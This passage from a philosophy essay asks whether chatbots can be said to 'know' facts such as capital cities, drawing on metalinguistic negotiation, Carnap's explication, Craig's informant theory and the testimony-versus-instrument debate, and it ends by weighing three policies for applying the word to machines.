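These verdicts apply to one pair of opponents. Cappelen and Dever claim that chatbots have minds, so their disagreement with Goddu and colleagues is less verbal. Two engineers who accept the same test results but disagree about whether to say "knows" or "stores" may be having a wholly verbal dispute. Balcerak Jackson (2014), in *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness*, treats being merely verbal as a defect in a discussion. If that is right, the engineers' discussion can be defective even if other people's questions about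 what a model knows are good ones.

Paul's disagreement with the critics has also become less verbal. Under the 2023 definition, Goddu and colleagues could accept the facts and reject the label. But her 2026 account implies that a language model acts when it writes. Goddu and colleagues have to reject that claim, and they can do so without using the word "know".

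## If the parties mean different things by "know", what is left to argue about?

Yildirim and Paul agree with their critics about what a chatbot does with simple facts such as the capital of Australia. They disagree mostly about whether to call this knowing. People often argue about how to use a word even when they agree about everything else, and sometimes they have good reason to.

### Arguing about how to use a word

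Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted the same chilli. Oscar says that it's spicy and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes but not about how hot a dish must be to count as "spicy". Their disagreement matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of exchange a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each speaker recommends a way of using a word by using it that way.

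Not every exchange about usage is a negotiation. Suppose a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and her host nods towards a guest and says, "He's tall." She can already see the man's height, so she learns only how people there use the word. If someone contradicted the host, one of them would be wrong about local usage. Oscar and Callie have no such fact to appeal to, because they are setting the threshold for their own kitchen.

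Another of Plunkett and Sundell's examples is a radio debate about whether a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes should include the racehorse Secretariat. Both sides knew how fast the horse was and which races he had won. One side applied "athlete" to animals and the other never did, so each could be saying something true in its own sense. They probably cared about the word because it is a form of praise, and they disagreed about whether a horse deserves it.

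More can depend on the choice of a definition. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain comparable to that of death, organ failure or the permanent loss of an important bodily function. Two people could agree that waterboarding is torture by the UN's definition but not by the department's. They would still have to decide which definition a law on the treatment of prisoners should use.

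The two sides of the argument about chatbots may be negotiating over "know" in the same way. Goddu and colleagues could be right in their sense of the word, and Yildirim and Paul in theirs, while each side also recommends its sense to others. They would still have to argue about whatever depends on the word, such as whether people should check a chatbot's answers.

*Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* objects that this analysis implies that competent speakers don't realize what they are saying, since most people in such arguments believe they are discussing chilli or horses. It also argues that people can recommend a usage in this way only if they know they mean different things by the word. Goddu and colleagues may well meet that condition, because they had Yildirim and Paul's definition in front of them. They would probably still insist that they were describing language models,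 not recommending a way of talking. Plunkett and Sundell don't count such protests against the analysis, because they think people are often wrong about how their own language works.

Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two engineers might negotiate over whether to write "knows" or "stores" only to keep a user manual consistent. Two doctors might use "know" in exactly the same way and still disagree about whether a chatbot should advise patients. So anyone who thinks the argument about "know" is worth having needs to say what depends on the outcome.

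### Carnap's criteria for a better concept

Conceptual engineering means revising what a word means to serve some purpose better. In the version that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, a theorist replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates it with planets. When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, the everyday concept didn't settle whether it was a tenth planet, so they wrote a definition, which excluded both Eris and Pluto.

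Carnap set four criteria for a good replacement. His example was replacing "warmer", as judged by feel, with temperature. The table applies these criteria to Paul's proposal that knowledge is information that flexibly guides action.

| Criterion | Temperature | Paul's concept of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: one can use it in most cases where people used the old concept | Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature | When people know something, the information usually can guide what they do |
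| Exactness: it has explicit rules of use | Thermometers supply the rules | No rule says how much flexibility is enough, or which uses of language are proper |
| Fruitfulness: it helps in stating general laws | It appears in the law that relates the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas | It needs generalisations that hold for worms, people and chatbots alike |
| Simplicity | The rules and laws are simple | The basic idea is simple, but the qualifications are less so |

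A replacement only has to meet each criterion well enough. According to De Benedetto (2023), Carnap explained in a reply to a critic that whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task. The vagueness of "flexible" does little harm if the task is to compare people with chatbots, since both use what they have learned for many different ends. It does more harm if the task is to decide whether a worm or a self-adjusting thermostat knows anything.

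Paul's concept does less well on fruitfulness. We can expect a chatbot with flexible, action-guiding information about Canberra to use it in several kinds of task, but that is already part of the definition. Learning that the chatbot belongs in the same class as roundworms and people tells us almost nothing about the mistakes it will make. Yildirim and Paul's narrower distinction, between using a world model and relying on familiar phrasing, does predict mistakes. So the distinctions Paul draws within knowledge do better on Carnap's criteria than the broad concept that covers all of it. Her defenders can fairly say that the concept is new and may yet prove fruitful, since physicists had thermometers long before they had the gas law.

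Paul's revision of "belief" has a different weakness. An instrumental belief guides what a model writes in the way a belief would, so one needs the ordinary concept of belief to decide whether a model has one. Temperature is different, because one can read a thermometer without judging how warm the room feels. Pinder calls an explication partial if the theory keeps the old concept alongside the new one, and full if the new concept replaces the old. Paul's revision can therefore only be partial. This isn't a flaw in itself, but any unclarity in the ordinary concept carries over into the new one.

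### Does a new concept change the subject?

P. F. Strawson, the critic to whom Carnap replied, complained in 1963 that to answer a philosophical question about an everyday concept by supplying a scientific concept is "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Similarly, someone who asks whether a chatbot knows the capital of Australia, and is told that it has flexible, action-guiding information, may think this answers a different question.

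Pinder thinks this familiar summary leaves out most of Strawson's argument. Strawson argued that people use everyday concepts for many purposes that science doesn't share, such as pleading in court and judging someone's character, and that philosophical puzzles arise from those uses. If an object feels warm to one person and cold to another, we may wonder whether it is really warm, really cold or neither, and we can't find out by measuring its temperature. Strawson thought that solving such a puzzle requires saying which step in the reasoning is wrong, or why its conclusion is acceptable after all, and explaining why things seemed otherwise.

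We can state the puzzle about chatbots in this form:

1. A system that correctly answers almost every question about capital cities knows what the capitals are.
2. Nothing can know a fact without believing it.
3. Chatbots have no beliefs.

Many people find each of these claims plausible, but if a chatbot does answer almost every such question correctly, at least one of them is false. Introducing a new sense of "know" doesn't show which. Paul's account helps explain why all three are tempting. In people, the information that produces right answers nearly always comes with conviction, so it rarely matters which of the two we mean by "knowing". A chatbot may have the information without the conviction. Explaining where the puzzle comes from meets part of Strawson's demand, but it doesn't show which claim is false when "know" and "belief" have their everyday meanings.

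They may still disagree about whether the everyday meaning of "know" settles whether chatbots know things. It may leave the question open, just as the everyday meaning of "planet" may have left open whether Eris was a planet. In that case, Paul would be extending the concept to a new case, not changing the subject. Goddu and colleagues would reply that the everyday meaning already excludes chatbots, just as it excludes maps.

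Whichever is right, Strawson's remark about purposes helps show what a revision should achieve. Brun (2015) describes explication as re-engineering concepts specifically for theoretical purposes. A concept of knowledge that suits scientists who compare worms with people might serve a patient badly in deciding whether to act on a chatbot's advice. We therefore need some idea of what people use "know" for before we can judge a revision of it.

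### What is "know" for?

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig asked why every human society would need a concept like knowledge. People need true beliefs about their surroundings but can't find everything out for themselves, so they depend on others, some of whom are better placed to answer a given question. If you want to know whether the river has flooded, for example, you want someone who has come from that direction. Craig hypothesized that people use "know" to mark good informants.

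For Craig, a good informant is someone within reach who is likely enough to be right about the question, and whom the person asking can recognise as such. An expert whom nobody can tell apart from impostors is no help. Craig also thought that the concept would gradually become less tied to one person's needs, because people recommend informants to one another without knowing how much will depend on the answer. This would explain why "know" has come to imply more than being right often enough for the person who happens to be asking, and why we can say that a spy knows a secret she will never tell.

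In a related proposal, the psychologist Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue that representing what others know is a more basic ability than representing what they believe, and that it evolved for learning from others. Psychologists had long assumed that we think about other people's minds mainly to predict and explain their behaviour, which makes it important to represent their beliefs. But children learn to say that someone doesn't know where a marble is before they learn to say that she has a false belief about where it is. Adults also judge more quickly whether someone knows a fact than whether she believes it.

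Phillips and colleagues draw on an experiment with monkeys by Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019). Each monkey watched a person see fruit go into one of two containers. A screen then blocked the person's view. In some trials the container moved off the fruit and back, while in others the fruit moved out and back. Either way, the fruit ended up where the person had last seen it, so any belief she had about its location was still true. The monkeys expected her to reach for the fruit if only the container had moved, but not if the fruit had. They conclude that monkeys keep track of whether a person is still in touch with the facts, not whether she has a true belief.

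Phillips and colleagues also point out that you can think of someone as knowing more than you do. If your friend can play the zither and you can't, you know that she knows how, although you couldn't say what she knows. You can predict very little from this about what she will do next, but you do know whom to ask for lessons. Several psychologists who commented on the proposal pointed out that thinking of others this way helps only if you can find out who really does know. Phillips and colleagues accept this, and cite evidence that infants prefer to learn from people who have shown that they are knowledgeable.

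Each proposal gives a reason for wanting "know" to apply to some systems and not others, though neither is a theory of what knowledge is. Phillips and colleagues say theirs concerns how creatures represent knowledge, and people could have a concept for picking out informants and still apply it wrongly.

### Ninety-five right answers and five unmarked errors

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about capitals and gets 95 right, and nothing in its answers indicates which five are wrong. The chatbot is a very good informant for someone who wants to win a quiz, but someone about to post her passport to an embassy may find a one-in-twenty chance of the wrong city too high. Even the quiz player should be careful about relying on many answers at once, because if the errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all correct is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

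Suppose another chatbot is equally accurate but marks ten of its 100 answers as doubtful, and those ten include all five errors. Someone who wanted to catch every error would have to check only those ten, whereas with the chatbot that marks nothing she would have to check all 100. Craig's hypothesis distinguishes the two chatbots, because only the second lets people recognise when it is likely to be right.

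On Craig's hypothesis, the chatbot that marks nothing is a good informant only for people who can tolerate a 5% risk of error. The word "know" also has to serve people who can't, so the hypothesis counts against saying without qualification that this chatbot knows the capitals. The verdict on a single fact may be different. If all five errors concerned small island states, anyone who had noticed this could tell which answers to doubt, and Canberra would not be among them. But the chatbot doesn't reveal this pattern, so users would have to discover it themselves.

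Phillips and colleagues' proposal gives a different result. Someone who already has the right answers will tend to credit the chatbot with knowing the 95 and not the other five, as a teacher does when marking a quiz. She may credit it with fewer if she thinks some of its right answers were coincidences, like the fruit that happened to return to its place. But someone who needs to ask doesn't have the right answers, so if she thinks the chatbot knows its capitals, she will learn 95 truths and pick up five falsehoods.

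People who think of a chatbot as a knower may also take its errors as facts about the world, without noting where they came from. Phillips and colleagues did not test this with chatbots, so it is only a prediction from their account. On that account, when you treat someone as knowing something, you relate her to the world as you yourself take it to be, without keeping a separate record of what she thinks. Treating her as merely believing something does require a separate record, which can be false. If that is right, "the chatbot thinks it's Canberra" could be safer to say than "the chatbot knows it's Canberra", though a sceptic would object to both.

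### Learning from a source that doesn't know

You can learn from a thermometer that the room is at 17 degrees, but the thermometer doesn't know this. Craig allowed for such cases by distinguishing informants from sources of information. If a woman comes in with a dripping umbrella, you can learn from the umbrella that it's raining. If you ask her and she tells you, she is your informant. He thought "know" was for picking out informants, who can work out what you want to find out and try to help. So even a perfectly reliable chatbot might be only a source of information.

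A source that can speak doesn't necessarily know what it says. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils can come to know that humans evolved from earlier species, although she doesn't believe it and so, on most accounts, doesn't know it. Their knowledge depends on whether what she says is reliable, not on what she believes. The same could be true of people who learn capital cities from a chatbot.

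Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take this idea much further. They argue that whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker had in mind. A language model, on their view, has no such intentions, so if it produces the sentence, there is no fact about which kind of bat the sentence refers to.

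Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the output to a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand in the shape of an English sentence. Someone who saw it would automatically read it as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call the result ersatz meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat can. She takes "bat" to mean the animal because only then would the reply be relevant and likely to be informative. They say people can gain knowledge in this way from output that has no meaning of its own.

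But ersatz meaning can't be the whole explanation, since the ant's trail has it too, and nobody could learn from the trail that a bat was stuck in a window. The ant would have taken the same path whether or not there was a bat. A chatbot's reply about bats is different because facts about bats help to explain it, through the people who wrote about them. If this connection is dependable enough, a reader can gain knowledge from the reply, whether the words have real meaning or only the meaning she gives them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how this knowledge arises, but they hold that it can't come from testimony, because a model that means nothing doesn't tell anyone anything.

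### Testimony or instrument reading?

When a person tells you something, she vouches for it. You can ask her how she knows, and you can blame her if she was careless. Many philosophers think you may usually believe her without first checking her record, partly because she has a reputation to protect. An instrument can't vouch for its readings, so to trust a thermometer you need some reason to think it works in the conditions you are using it in. A thermometer that is accurate in a living room may be useless in an oven.

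If a chatbot's answers are instrument readings, its fluency is no reason to trust it. A user would need evidence about how it performs on the kind of question she is asking, and a good record on capital cities would not reassure her about medicines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also worry that if people believe chatbots because they mistake the output for assertions, the mistake might undermine their justification even when the answers are reliable. This seems too severe for someone who also knows the chatbot has a good record, since the record gives her a good reason for her belief even if she mistakes the output for assertions. The problem is more serious for someone who believes the chatbot only because it sounded like a person who knew.

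The instrument view also makes it clearer who is responsible for errors. Suppose a travel agent asks a chatbot for the address of an embassy and passes the answer on to a customer, who sends her passport to the wrong city. It would be pointless to hold the chatbot responsible, because it can't compensate anyone. The makers may be responsible if they advertised it as reliable for addresses, and the agent if he should have checked. The agent gave the customer ordinary testimony and vouched for the address when he passed it on, even if he got it from something like an instrument reading.

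However, a chatbot differs from an instrument like a thermometer, which reports one quantity on a fixed scale and can't answer follow-up questions. A chatbot will answer questions on nearly any subject, and when a user asks how it knows, it can offer reasons or name a web page. If she opens the page and believes what she reads there, she is relying on the testimony of whoever wrote it, and the chatbot has only helped her find it. If she accepts the chatbot's reasons without checking them, she is treating it as an informant, even if she calls it an instrument.

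A company that sells a chatbot could be responsible for the chatbot's errors even if everyone agreed that it knew every capital in the world, so it would be a mistake to deny that chatbots know things only to keep their makers responsible. A hospital is responsible for the mistakes of its doctors, who know a great deal, and the owner of a guide dog may have to pay for damage the dog does on a route it knows well.

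### Three policies for the word

If people could agree on a policy for using "know" about machines, one option would be to use the word broadly, for people, animals and machines. Many people already talk this way, and it is often convenient. A user who is told "The chatbot knows your car is green but doesn't know your address" quickly learns what to expect. Using the word broadly would also suit Paul's project of comparing very different knowers.

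Under the broad policy, listeners will expect too much of the chatbot, such as a warning whenever it is unsure. The policy also makes it easy to confuse one kind of claim with another. For example, an engineer who has shown only that a model gives right answers can say that it "knows", and her readers may think she has shown that it has beliefs.

Another option is to qualify the word, as in "the chatbot instrumentally knows that Canberra is the capital". This helps in academic writing, where authors can define their terms and readers can look them up. But qualifications tend to get lost. A journalist reporting that language models have instrumental knowledge may well write a headline saying they have knowledge.

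Qualified words also multiply. Krzanowski and Lipińska use "KnowledgeS" in the title of their paper, and other researchers could easily add their own terms. Readers would then have to learn each term and work out whether any two meant the same thing. "Instrumentally knows" also sounds like a way of knowing, although it might work like "toy duck", which doesn't refer to a kind of duck.

The remaining option is to stop using "know" for machines and say what they do. For example, one could say that a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about capitals, or that it used the colour of the user's car from an earlier message. These statements are more informative than "it knows", and people on both sides could accept them. Having to write this way would often make people realise they weren't sure what they had meant by "know".

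This policy has drawbacks too. It makes sentences longer, and few people would keep to it in conversation. The replacement words can also mislead, since "stores" suggests a database with one record for each fact, and "outputs" suggests that nothing interesting happened before the answer appeared. The policy would be hard to justify if a future system met every condition that the critics set, including having needs and goals of its own. People who had got used to never saying that machines know things might be slow to notice that this system met the conditions.

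Which drawbacks matter most depends partly on whether the word "know" changes how much people trust a system. Goddu and colleagues consider it dangerous to credit language models with knowledge, and it is plausible that people check answers less when they think a system knows things. The worry is reasonable, but the effect would need to be measured. Researchers could give two groups the same 100 answers about capitals, five of them wrong, and tell one group that the chatbot "knows about" capitals and the other that it "generates answers about" them. They would need to count both the wrong answers that each group accepted and the correct answers that it rejected, because a description that made people distrust everything would be no improvement.

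The policy can also vary by setting. Someone playing a quiz with friends can harmlessly say that the chatbot knows capital cities. In a research paper, a defined term or a plain description of the results is better, because readers need to see exactly what the evidence supports. A company that sells a chatbot for medical advice should publish its error rate for each kind of question and explain how users can recognise a doubtful answer. Patients would need that information even if philosophers agreed about what "know" means.
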